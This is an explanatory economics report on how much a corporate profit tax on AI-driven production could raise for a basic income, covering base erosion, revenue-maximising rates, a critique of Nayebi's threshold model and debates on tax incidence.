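# Taxing the profits of automated production: how much a corporate tax can capture before capital and profits move

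## What a profit tax on automated production would tax, and how the base can escape

A tax on the profits of automated production is a corporate income tax on companies that produce mainly with machines and software and need few employees. Most countries already tax corporate profit. The argument for relying much more on that tax starts from a forecast that if artificial intelligence takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, income now paid as wages will become profit. Governments would then collect less from wages when more people needed support. Many who expect this want to spend the revenue on a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement.

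In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the idea to American policymakers in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, which investors pay when they sell assets at a profit, could fund a universal basic income. He does not give a rate, specify which companies are relevant, or estimate the revenue. The proposal rests on his expectation that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". On an accompanying page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic reserves such measures for a scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment. It lists public investment funds and shared ownership alongside basic income, and says it is less certain of the right answers in that scenario.

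But taxable profit does not necessarily grow when profit does. The rest of this report covers how far the two can diverge, starting with the example of a single job.

### From a wage to a profit

Take 100,000 dollars of work, counting everything the employer spends on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes a "tax wedge" for such cases: income tax plus the social security contributions of employee and employer, minus cash benefits, as a share of labour cost. The OECD's *Overview* of labour taxation puts the average wedge in 2025 at 35.1 per cent for a single worker without children on the average wage. Governments therefore collect about 35,100 dollars and the worker takes home 64,900. The American wedge is 30.0 per cent, the Belgian 52.5. (The average worker in these figures costs about 74,000 dollars, so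 at 100,000 the true share would be somewhat higher wherever income tax rates rise with earnings.)

If an AI system does the same work instead and customers still pay the same price for it, the company no longer has a wage to deduct. If the system cost nothing to run, the whole 100,000 dollars would be profit. The tax would be 24,200 dollars at 24.20 per cent, the average top corporate rate in OECD countries according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. But an AI system costs money to run, and as Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* stresses in a similar comparison, a company owes tax only on what remains after its deductions.

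| Who does the work | Amount taxed | Tax due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human employee, average OECD wedge | 100,000 | 35,100 |
| AI system with no running costs | 100,000 | 24,200 |
| AI system with 40,000 of running costs | 60,000 | 14,520 |
| The same, and the company spends the other 60,000 on servers that it deducts at once | 0 | 0 |

The table overstates the loss in some respects. The 40,000 dollars of running costs go to electricity firms and owners of data centres, who pay wages and taxes, though perhaps in another country. Shareholders owe a second tax when they receive dividends or sell their shares. The displaced employee may find other work.

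It also leaves out competition, which has the opposite effect. If rival companies buy the same AI system, the price of the work falls towards its cost, and the 60,000 dollars go to customers through lower prices. A corporate tax then collects nothing from that money because no company keeps it as profit. This is one reason some economists would rather tax consumption.

To raise the same 35,100 dollars in corporate tax as governments collected on the wage, an AI system replacing a worker who cost 100,000 dollars would have to yield about 145,000 dollars of taxable profit. That is possible, and Amodei's argument from growth requires roughly that much. Without the growth, public finances worsen even before anyone receives a basic income. At these average rates, if ten per cent of national income moved from wages to profit, governments would lose about 3.5 per cent of national income in labour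 taxes and gain at most 2.4 per cent in corporate tax.

OECD governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Social security contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, personal income tax 23.7 per cent and corporate tax 11.9 per cent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Wages accounted for most of the personal income tax in all 29 countries that could split it by source, so taxes on labour supplied somewhere between 37 and 49 per cent of the total, at least three times as much as corporate tax.

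American federal revenue depends even more on labour, which supplies about three quarters of it according to *The future of tax policy*, by the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026). (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.) *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, from the news site Transformer, gives 84 per cent, but it counts all individual income tax as a tax on workers, and about a fifth of that tax comes from business and investment income. Corporate tax matters more outside the rich world. Across 135 jurisdictions, it averages 17.3 per cent of tax revenue and 3.5 per cent of GDP, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*.

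### Which profit, and whose

The corporate tax base is the profit that remains taxable after the deductions the law allows. Economists divide that profit into two parts, and much of the disagreement over taxing it stems from this division.

Suppose a company spends a million dollars on servers, and investors would accept a return of 8 per cent a year given the risk. After operating and replacement costs, the servers earn 200,000 dollars a year. The first 80,000 is the normal return, the minimum that makes the investment worthwhile. The other 120,000 is rent, meaning profit above the normal return that comes from market power or from a scarce asset rivals cannot copy. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly positions among the likely sources of rent in an economy that runs on AI.

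A government can tax rent heavily without changing what the company does. A 50 per cent tax on the 120,000 of rent leaves the company 140,000 in all, still far above the 80,000 it needed. Taxing the normal return as well can stop an investment. If a less profitable project costs the same million and earns 90,000, a 25 per cent tax on all of its earnings leaves 67,500. That is less than the 80,000 investors require, so the company does not buy the servers. A 50 per cent tax on only the 10,000 of rent would have left 85,000, and the project would have gone ahead.

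Tax offices cannot observe rent directly, so they rely on deductions to separate it, imperfectly, from the normal return. One method, an "allowance for corporate equity", lets the company subtract a normal return on the money its shareholders put in. In the server example, an allowance of 8 per cent reduces the base from 200,000 to 120,000, and a tax of 25 per cent collects 30,000. The statutory rate, the one written in the law, is 25 per cent, while the effective rate, tax paid divided by profit before tax, is 15 per cent. A low effective rate is therefore not proof of avoidance, since here the allowance lowers it by design.

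Expensing, which means deducting the whole cost of an investment in the year it is made, works differently. If the company has other profits to set the deduction against, writing off a million dollars saves it 250,000 in tax, so it spends only 750,000 of its own money. The tax then takes a quarter of each year's 200,000 and leaves 150,000. That is a 20 per cent return on 750,000, the same return the company would have earned without the tax. In effect, the government has bought a quarter of the project and collects a quarter of what it earns. Such a tax does not discourage the thin project, but it reduces government revenue in the year of the purchase.

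For a hypothetical investment earning 20 per cent before tax, the OECD's *Corporate effective tax rates* puts the effective rate in 2025 at an average of 20.5 per cent across 105 jurisdictions, against an average statutory rate of 21.7 per cent. Ninety of the 105 let companies write off equipment faster than it wears out, and six grant an allowance for corporate equity. For a project that only just breaks even, the median effective rate was 16.6 per cent. A company choosing between countries looks mainly at the rate on the profitable investment, while one deciding how much to build in a country it has already chosen looks at the break-even rate. Both rates are calculated from the tax rules and don't account for profit that multinationals move on paper. The Windfall Trust puts Google's worldwide effective rate at about 15.6 per cent.

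A profit tax also needs a rule for which government may tax the profit. An AI company might have its headquarters in the United States, a data centre in Finland and paying subscribers in France. Under source taxation, which follows production, Finland taxes the profit that the data centre earns. Under residence taxation, the United States taxes the profit because the company or its owners are based there. Under destination taxation, France taxes it because the customers are there. Real systems mix these principles, and the mix determines who gains from automation. The Windfall Trust reports that Google pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. Traditionally, a company with no significant physical presence in France could sell billions of dollars of advertising there and owe France no corporate tax.

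### Four ways out

A company that faces a higher tax on profit can build its next data centre in a country with a lower rate. Economists call the ease of moving investment this way capital mobility. New investment is much more mobile than existing investment, since a finished building stays where it is.

A company can postpone its shareholders' taxes by retaining its earnings, since shareholders owe tax only when they receive dividends or sell their shares at a gain. If the company spends those earnings on deductible equipment, it also owes less corporate tax. Korinek and Lockwood describe an extreme version, in which AI systems run companies by themselves, reinvest nearly all the surplus in computing capacity and report hardly any taxable profit.

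A multinational can use profit shifting to book profit in a low-tax country without moving the activity that earned it. It usually does this through transfer prices, the prices one part of the company charges another. If a French subsidiary pays an affiliate in a low-tax country 90 million euros a year for the right to use an AI model, its taxable profit in France is 90 million euros lower, even though no engineers or servers have moved.

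Or it can invest less. The thin server project above then goes ahead nowhere, and no government has anything to tax.

Companies that can use all four of these pay much of today's corporate tax. In the OECD's data for 60 jurisdictions, large multinationals paid 44.5 per cent of all corporate tax in 2023. The same data show that profits don't match where companies have their staff and buildings, especially in the low-tax centres known as investment hubs, although the OECD warns that high inflation in 2023 may have distorted the figures.

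Experts disagree about how much these problems limit the tax. Spencer Bastani, a Swedish public-finance economist, told Transformer that capital taxes would have to rise a lot to make up for a big fall in labour's share of income, and that capital would leave unless countries acted together. Bret Bogenschneider, who teaches accounting at Texas A&M University, replied that coordination is unnecessary. He said that high-tax countries already have most of the economic activity, and that companies that are reinvesting have little taxable income after deductions.

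Rich countries may be able to sustain high rates because they have large markets and skilled workers, so the comparison between countries is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them doubled its rate. Bogenschneider's remark about deductions is sound, but those deductions would limit how much the tax could raise for a basic income. Companies building AI infrastructure as fast as they can have large deductions, so the tax would spare their investment but collect little from them while the building lasted.

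### The rate that raises the most

One formula combines the ways the base can escape. If the tax rate is t, companies keep a share 1 − t of their profit. Let the tax base be (1 − t)^e, as a fraction of the profit companies would report if there were no tax. The exponent e is the elasticity of the tax base, the percentage by which taxable profit rises when the share companies keep rises by one per cent.

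Raising the rate from 20 to 28 per cent, for example, cuts the share of profits that companies keep from 80 to 72 per cent, a fall of a tenth. With e = 1, the base also falls by a tenth, but revenue still grows by 26 per cent. With e = 3, the base falls by 27 per cent and revenue grows by only 2 per cent.

Revenue is the rate times the base:

R = t(1 − t)^e

It is zero at a rate of zero, and zero again at 100 per cent, when companies have no reason to report any profit. In between it has one peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − t)^e = e·t·(1 − t)^(e−1). Dividing both sides by (1 − t)^(e−1) leaves 1 − t = e·t, and so

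t = 1/(1 + e)

| Elasticity e | Rate at the peak | Share of the base that remains | Revenue, as a share of the untaxed base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 11% |

The third column is the capture rate, the share of the targeted profit that the tax reaches. It varies little down the table, but revenue varies a great deal because a government facing a high e has to stop at a much lower rate. With e = 3, a 50 per cent tax would collect about 6 per cent of the untaxed base, compared with 11 per cent at a rate of 25 per cent.

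A country that acts alone faces a higher e than all countries acting together, because two of the four ways to escape the tax involve moving production or profit to another country. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone country's elasticity is 3, and that 2 of the 3 comes from companies building abroad or booking profit there. If every country raised its rate by the same amount, neither move would save any tax. Companies could still hold on to earnings or invest less, so e would be 1, and the revenue-maximising rate would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. If one sizeable country kept its rate low, e would rise again by part of the 2.

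The same arithmetic gives each country a motive to undercut the others, because profit that one government loses is often profit that another can tax. The long fall in tax rates is consistent with this. The Tax Foundation's world average was 40.18 per cent in 1980. In the OECD's separate series, the average fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.2 per cent in 2020, and it is again 21.2 per cent in 2026. Yet revenue held up, and the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) describes receipts in 2023 as historically high relative to GDP. These figures alone don't establish a value for e, because multinationals' profits grew strongly in recent years for reasons that may not involve tax.

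The value of e depends partly on tax law. Expensing lowers the part that comes from companies investing less, and strict rules on transfer prices lower the part that comes from booking profit abroad. It also depends on the source of the profit, because a company can quickly move a licence to use an AI model abroad but cannot move the rent from an oil field.

Even if e is known exactly, the peak is an upper limit on the rate and a poor target. Take e = 1 and an untaxed base of 100 dollars. Raising the rate from 45 to 50 per cent increases revenue from 24.75 to 25 dollars but shrinks the base from 55 to 50, so the country loses 20 dollars of reported profit for every extra dollar of revenue. Some of that profit now appears in another country's accounts. Some would have come from servers that companies no longer buy, and that loss hurts shareholders, construction workers who would have had the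 contract, and customers who would have had a cheaper service. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government. A government that gives any weight to those losses will set its rate below the peak, and how far below depends on how much of its tax falls on rent.

In the year after a rate rise, most of the machines are already in place and the tax base hardly moves, so early receipts overstate what the new rate will raise in later years. Investment responds later, when companies decide where to put the next generation of equipment, which for AI hardware happens every few years.

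## A model of a basic income paid from AI profits

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculated how productive AI must become before the public's share of its profits could give every American adult 1,000 dollars a month. AI would need to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation if the public kept taking about 15 per cent of the profits, or about three times as productive if it took a third. This was meant as a worst case, in which automation creates no new jobs.

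The first of these results cannot be right, because it requires capital to earn more than GDP. But the budget condition behind it is sound, and it gives the minimum profits that a government would have to be able to tax.

### How the model works

GDP in the model comes from many tasks. Machines do a fixed share α of them and people do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital that buys machines to read scans instantly but hires no more nurses will not treat many more patients. Economists measure how easily machine work can replace human work with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of machine work to human work rises when the relative price of machine work falls by one per cent. The model assumes σ is below 1, so the scarcer kind of work limits total output.

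With K for the stock of machines, L for labour and A for general productivity, output is

Y = A·[(γα)^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−α)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, a negative number when σ is below 1. The factor γ stands for AI capability. It equals 1 for the automation that existed before AI, and a higher γ gives the automated tasks more weight, much as if machines had taken over a larger share of the tasks.

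Households save a constant fraction of output. Over time this fixes the ratio of capital to yearly output, κ, at the saving rate divided by the sum of growth and depreciation. Capital's share of GDP, its return times its quantity divided by output, is then

R = (γα)^(1−ρ)·(Aκ)^ρ

The public receives a share Θ of capital's income, either through a profit tax or because the state owns some of the capital (the idea behind the Sanders bill, which has its own section below). Before that, a fraction c goes on running AI systems, training them and keeping them safe. If the transfer costs B, the budget balances when

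B/Y = Θ(1 − c)·R

Substituting the expression for R and solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [(B/Y) / (Θ(1 − c)·α^(1−ρ)·(Aκ)^ρ)]^σ

### The calibration and its results

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/Y | Transfer as a share of GDP | 0.11 | 12,000 dollars a year per adult, about 3.1 trillion in all |
| Θ | Public share of capital's income | 0.145 | Effective federal corporate tax rate |
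| c | Share lost to costs | 0.6 | An estimate of OpenAI's gross margin, about 40 per cent |
| α | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 | A World Economic Forum survey of employers' expectations for 2027 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution | 0.66 | Midpoint of published American estimates, 0.45 to 0.87 |
| κ | Capital divided by yearly output | 3.3 | Saving of 22 per cent, growth of 1.1 and depreciation of 5.6 |
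| A | General productivity | 1.08 | Official index, with 2017 set to 1 |

At γ = 1 these values give capital 14 per cent of GDP. After costs, the public's share of that is 0.145 × 0.4 × 0.14, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. The transfer costs 11 per cent of GDP, about 13.5 times as much. Capital's share grows in proportion to γ raised to the power 1/σ, so γ has to reach 13.5^0.66, or 5.6. If Θ is one third, γ has to reach 3.2.

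Higher costs raise the threshold. With Θ at 14.5 per cent, the threshold is about 5 if c is 0.5 and about 8 if c is 0.75. Nayebi warns that heavier public oversight could raise c and undo part of the gain from a higher Θ. Once the public takes more than half of the profits, raising Θ further lowers the threshold only slightly.

If γ doubled every year from 2025, it would cross the threshold in about 2028. Doubling every two years gives 2031, every five years 2038 and every ten years 2052. These dates are very uncertain because nobody measures γ. Nayebi's possible proxies for its growth rate include the length of the software tasks AI can finish and how accurately language models predict text. Neither measures what machines earn across the whole economy, and their doubling times differ by a factor of more than ten.

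Nayebi also models market power, adding a pure profit of 1/(mε) of GDP to capital's income when m equal firms supply AI capital. Here ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent. With ε set to 1 and the other values as above, the threshold is 5.6 under perfect competition, 5.4 with ten firms, 4.9 with three and 3.4 under monopoly. It makes sense that the threshold falls as competition weakens, since competition turns profit into lower prices, but the size of the fall does not make sense. With m and ε both equal to 1, the monopolist's pure profit alone is 100 per cent of GDP, and the formula adds the ordinary return on capital to that. Nayebi stresses that the finding concerns funding and is not an endorsement of monopoly.

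### A profit larger than the economy

The competitive case has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Solving the budget condition for capital's share instead of for γ gives

R = (B/Y) / (Θ(1 − c))

A transfer of 11 per cent of GDP requires capital to earn this share however capable AI becomes and whatever the values of α, σ and κ. With Θ at 0.145 and c at 0.6, the share is 0.11/0.058, or 190 per cent of GDP. Capital cannot earn more than 100 per cent, because GDP is the sum of the incomes that people and capital earn in producing it.

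| Public share Θ | Capital share needed, c = 0.6 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5% | 190% | 152% | 76% |
| One third | 83% | 66% | 33% |

The result for a public share of one third therefore still holds as accounting, but the result for today's share fails for both positive values of c. The paper's later version, retitled *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026), uses a c of 0.6 and still sets no upper limit on capital's share.

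The formula can overshoot because it includes only capital's income. The shares of capital and labour add up to one in the production function, but the threshold calculation holds κ at 3.3 while γ rises, and capital's share passes 100 per cent when γ is about 3.7. Any higher γ, including the central result of 5.6, is impossible because it would require negative labour income.

A deeper problem is that raising γ, which represents a more capable AI, lowers output when it should not. Because ρ is negative, a bigger term inside the brackets means less output. With the paper's values and the same machines and workers as at the start, doubling γ from 1 to 2 lowers GDP by about 36 per cent.

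Nayebi explains why γ does not multiply K, which would make each machine do the work of γ machines. When tasks complement one another, capital's share would then fall as machines improve. With κ unchanged, a 5.6-fold improvement would cut it from 14 per cent of GDP to about 6. This is a real economic effect. If machines become far better at work they already do, the price of that work drops, and spending moves to the human work that is still scarce. Capital's share rises much more readily when AI takes over tasks that people now do, but the model holds the automated share of tasks fixed at 42 per cent. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that better AI will by itself raise the money for a basic income.

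### Do the costs count twice?

The required share depends heavily on c, and 0.6 is almost certainly too high for the whole economy because it comes from the margin of a single company, OpenAI. Much of what OpenAI spends on computing is revenue for cloud providers and chipmakers, which earn profits of their own, and what it pays its engineers is wages. GDP counts only the value each company adds to what it buys, so it already excludes purchases between companies, and wages are in labour's share. Deducting 60 per cent of capital's income for these costs therefore subtracts them twice.

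One large cost does remain inside capital's income as the model measures it, namely depreciation. With κ at 3.3 and 5.6 per cent of the capital wearing out each year, replacement costs 18 per cent of GDP, and a profit tax normally allows companies to deduct it over time. Replacing c with this deduction changes the condition to

R = (B/Y)/Θ + 0.18

At today's Θ, capital would need to earn 94 per cent of GDP, which is arithmetically possible but would leave almost nothing for wages. If Θ were one third, it would need to earn 51 per cent. This version seems the fairest reading of the model, and it is much more favourable to the proposal than the paper's own figures. It also shows a weakness in the starting point, because the 14 per cent of GDP that capital earns at γ = 1 would not cover depreciation.

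American capital actually earns far more than 14 per cent of output. Labour's share in the nonfarm business sector was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). That leaves about 47 per cent for capital. Starting the model from 47 per cent would lower the threshold from 5.6 to about 2.5, but capital's share would reach 100 per cent at a γ of only 1.6, and the 190 per cent requirement would not change.

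For the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up slightly less than half of gross domestic income. A corporate tax does not cover most of the other half, which includes depreciation, the earnings of the self-employed, sales taxes and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The figure therefore does not mean that the 51 per cent capital share needed with Θ at one third has nearly been reached.

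US corporate earnings, the closest measure of the base for a profit tax, were 4.42 trillion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.37 per cent of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). A transfer of 11 per cent of GDP would take 82 per cent of those earnings. To fund it with a tax of one third on profits, profits would have to reach 33 per cent of GDP, two and a half times their current level, and with a tax of 14.5 per cent they would have to reach 76 per cent, more than five and a half times that level. The earnings figures cover all companies, including those unconnected with AI.

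### What growth would change

Growth makes the transfer easier to fund only if the transfer grows more slowly than the economy. Nayebi raises the transfer along with GDP, so it stays at 11 per cent of GDP as the country gets richer. This makes sense because, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out, a fixed nominal payment would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. The paper recommends considering a link to output or to the capital stock.

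Suppose the payment stays at 12,000 dollars anyway while GDP doubles from the 29.35 trillion dollars in the calibration. The cost falls to 5.3 per cent of GDP, and the profits needed at a rate of 14.5 per cent fall from 76 to 36 per cent of GDP. Amodei's argument that growth will create the tax base has real force here. A doubling would keep people at the same absolute standard of living with a much smaller claim on profits, although they would fall steadily behind everyone who owned shares. (In Nayebi's model, where growth comes only from general productivity at 1.1 per cent a year, a doubling takes 63 years.)

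The rest of the government's budget, however, would make the basic income harder to fund. Nayebi allocates the public's whole share of capital income to the transfer, but corporate tax already pays for other things. Revenue from wage taxes would also fall. If capital's share rose to 76 per cent, labour would keep at most 24 per cent of GDP, compared with about 50 now. At the American tax wedge of 30 per cent, governments would lose between 7 and 8 per cent of GDP in labour taxes, or roughly 70 per cent of the cost of the basic income. Savings on existing benefits could offset some of that loss.

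### The share that leaks away

The model so far assumes that the public receives all of its share, Θ. In its list of limitations, an earlier version of the paper adds a capture rate φ, the fraction of that share left after avoidance and other leakage to private owners. Revenue then becomes φΘ(1 − c)R, and the threshold rises by a factor of φ^(−σ).

If φ is 0.65, a value chosen purely for illustration, the exponent limits the rise in the threshold to a third, but the capital share needed rises by 54 per cent because it is proportional to 1/φ. With Θ at one third and c at 0.5, that share goes from 66 to 102 per cent of GDP, so the one case that had looked comfortable is impossible again. With c at zero, it would rise from 33 to 51 per cent, or from 51 to 69 per cent with depreciation deducted.

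The 14.5 per cent used for Θ is an effective rate, so it already reflects much of today's tax avoidance, and multiplying it by φ would count that avoidance twice. Nayebi takes the figure from a range of 13 to 16 per cent that GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives in *Corporate Income Tax* (2022) for profitable large corporations in 2008–2012. GAO also found that the effective rate fell from 16 per cent in 2014 to 9 per cent in 2018, after Congress had cut the statutory rate from 35 to 21 per cent. At 9 per cent, funding the transfer would require profits equal to 122 per cent of GDP, even with no other costs.

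The 2018 figure may be unusually low. *Corporate Tax Avoidance in the First Five Years*, by the American tax research group ITEP, found an average rate of 14.1 per cent in 2018–2022 among 342 large companies that were profitable in each of those years. So 14.5 per cent is a reasonable guess at the federal rate on steadily profitable companies. It leaves out state taxes and the tax shareholders pay on dividends, which would raise the public's share somewhat.

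No effective rate in the American figures is as high as a Θ of one third. If Θ is the statutory rate, the capture rate φ applies in full. If Θ is the rate the government actually achieves, φ is 1 by definition, but the statutory rate then has to be higher than Θ. With a capture rate of 0.65, it would have to be 51 per cent. The ratio of the rate paid in ITEP's sample to the 21 per cent statutory rate is 0.67, close to the illustrative 0.65, although part of the gap between the paid and statutory rates comes from deductions that Congress intended. The section on Apple and Ireland discusses how much of the gap comes from profit booked abroad.

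The 2026 version drops φ and defines Θ as the share that the public actually receives. Nayebi notes that a levy could raise the headline rate without raising this share if it deterred investment, drove companies abroad or led them to avoid it. He leaves out strategic profit shifting and says that policymakers must test the responses of investment, location and the tax base separately. The model therefore takes as given the share the public receives after these responses, which is what a finance ministry would most need to know.

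### When the base responds to the rate

Both Θ and φ are fixed in the model, so raising Θ from 14.5 per cent to a third multiplies revenue by 2.3. In practice φ would probably fall as Θ rose, and the elasticity formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much. The share of profit that companies keep falls from 85.5 to 66.7 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the base shrinks by 22 per cent and revenue grows 1.8-fold. With an elasticity of 3, that section's example for a country acting alone, the base shrinks by 53 per cent and revenue grows by only 9 per cent.

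Including an investment response through κ would not fix Nayebi's formula, because less saving means less capital, which lowers the threshold. If a tax drove away enough machines to halve κ, capital's share of GDP would rise by about 43 per cent and the threshold would fall from 5.6 to 4.4. This happens because each machine earns more when machines are scarce and tasks complement one another. But the transfer is a percentage of GDP, so it shrinks along with output, and people with fewer machines to work with earn lower wages.

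*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a separate model in which the supply of AI does respond to a tax on AI rent. Output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, while revenue as a share of output hardly changes. After a fall of that size, tax revenue would still cover a basic income set at 11 per cent of GDP, but the payment would be 9,360 dollars a year instead of 12,000.

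## The debate over taxing capital when machines do most of the work

Whether a tax on capital can pay for a basic income depends partly on whom the tax makes poorer. If owners can move their machines abroad or stop buying new ones, some of the cost falls on workers through lower wages. Economists were arguing about this long before AI, and the argument has revived because AI could both raise the income that capital earns and make capital easier to move.

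### The case for a worldwide tax

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that under full automation a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to rise indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

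They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools add little without extra workers to use them, so as owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. If robots could do the work of those extra workers, more machines would stay useful without more people, and capital's share would rise towards 100 per cent.

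People's wealth would then determine their income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel put it above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which are more likely than ordinary houses to gain value from AI. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

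They accept that the tax would slow growth in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, because it would discourage saving. Discouraging saving does not lower the growth rate when growth comes from better technology. They would especially tax large inheritances, which should discourage saving less because people care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending.

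### How quickly machines could leave

They argue that the tax would have to be global because automation makes capital more mobile. Capital moves mostly through new investment, so it leaves a taxed country sooner when it grows or wears out quickly.

In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. With 100 million dollars in each country and a return of 5 per cent, the investor has 10 million to reinvest in the first year, and the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years (Trammell and Patel say around a decade). At a return of 100 per cent, it has more than twice as much within a year.

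| Return after depreciation | Yearly depreciation | Taxed country after a year (millions) | Other country after a year (millions) | Time until the other has twice as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | 100 | 110 | 8.3 years |
| 100% | none | 100 | 300 | 7 months |
| 5% | 30% | 70 | 140 | 1 year |

The last row, which isn't in the essay, uses an estimate the essay cites that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 per cent of their value a year. The old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10 per cent. With chips that wear out this fast, the taxed country has half as much capital as the other after one year at an ordinary return. This part of the argument therefore applies to AI hardware now, without explosive growth, but it assumes that the investor moves every new dollar, however small the difference in tax.

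Automation would also remove the need for local workers, whose skills now help rich countries sustain high tax rates. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, at least until energy or minerals ran short. Rich countries would still have large markets, but these keep production there only when it has to be near customers.

The remaining reason, which seems the weakest of the three, is that companies could put machines in international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction. The owner of a data centre in orbit still has a legal home, shareholders and customers, and a government could tax the profit through any of them.

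Trammell and Patel leave out profit shifting, a large omission when analyzing a tax on AI profits, because they cannot tell whether automation would make it more or less of a problem.

They also expect international agreement to become harder. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, so large countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. The United States got Switzerland to abandon bank secrecy with a 2010 law that threatened uncooperative foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States. If machines could multiply without people, a low-tax country might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of all the countries that wanted to punish it.

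Land and minerals cannot move abroad, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so even a 100 per cent tax on those earnings would raise less than half of the 11 per cent of GDP that Nayebi's basic income costs. Natural resources' share of income is higher if it includes urban land, and it varies a great deal between countries, as Norway's oil shows.

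### Who pays when capital can move

In early models of the corporate tax, capital could not move abroad and its owners bore close to 100 per cent of the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Pays the Corporate Tax?* (2017).

The result reverses for a small country when capital is mobile. If investors can earn 4 per cent after tax elsewhere, a local tax of 20 per cent leads them to move capital abroad until the remaining machines earn 5 per cent before tax, or 4 per cent after it. The owners lose nothing, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The Congressional Research Service explains that labour bears the whole tax in the simplest model, where capital moves freely and customers see no difference between foreign and domestic goods.

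A big country has more influence than a small one on returns to capital worldwide. Randolph (2006), in *International Burdens of the Corporate Income Tax*, modelled two countries with perfectly mobile capital, using proportions that fit the American economy. In the model, domestic labour bore slightly more than 70 per cent of the tax. Capital owners everywhere also lost, because the capital that left the taxing country lowered returns abroad, but foreign workers gained from having more machines.

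*Who Bears the Burden of the Corporate Tax in The Open Economy?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by dropping the assumption that foreign goods are perfect substitutes for American ones. When American output shrinks, its price rises, so more capital stays. In this model domestic capital typically bears the tax, even if investors are very willing to hold foreign assets.

Who pays a corporate tax depends on both how easily capital can move and whether customers will accept a product made elsewhere. An answer that an AI system computes in Finland is as good to most customers as one computed in Ohio, so the economic models in which workers bear more of the tax probably fit AI services better than they fit most goods.

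### Albrecht's reply: workers pay even under a worldwide tax

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers would still pay even if every country taxed capital at the same rate, because owners can respond by saving less.

The economist Brian Albrecht starts from the return people require to save instead of spend, which he puts at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after tax. A new tax pushes the return below that minimum, so people spend some of the money that would have replaced worn-out machines. As machines become scarcer, each one earns more, until the pre-tax return has risen enough to give savers the after-tax return they require. By then there are fewer machines per worker, and wages are lower.

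Take a machine that costs 100 dollars, loses 10 dollars of value a year and must leave its owner 4 dollars after tax. Without a tax it has to earn 14 dollars. With a 20 per cent tax on what remains after depreciation, it has to earn 15, of which 10 cover the depreciation, 1 goes to the government and 4 go to the owner. Under competition, firms can pay 7 per cent more for machines only if they pay less for labour. For small changes the relation is

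fall in wages (%) = (capital's share ÷ labour's share) × rise in the cost of machines (%)

The table gives the exact long-run results for a Cobb-Douglas economy, in which the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant as the amount of capital changes.

| Capital's share of income | Fall in wages | Wages lost, as a share of untaxed output | Tax revenue, as a share of untaxed output |
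| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 24% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 73% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

In every row, workers lose more in wages than the tax collects, so even giving them all the revenue would leave them poorer. If Albrecht is right about savers, this is a strong argument against funding a basic income by taxing the normal return on capital.

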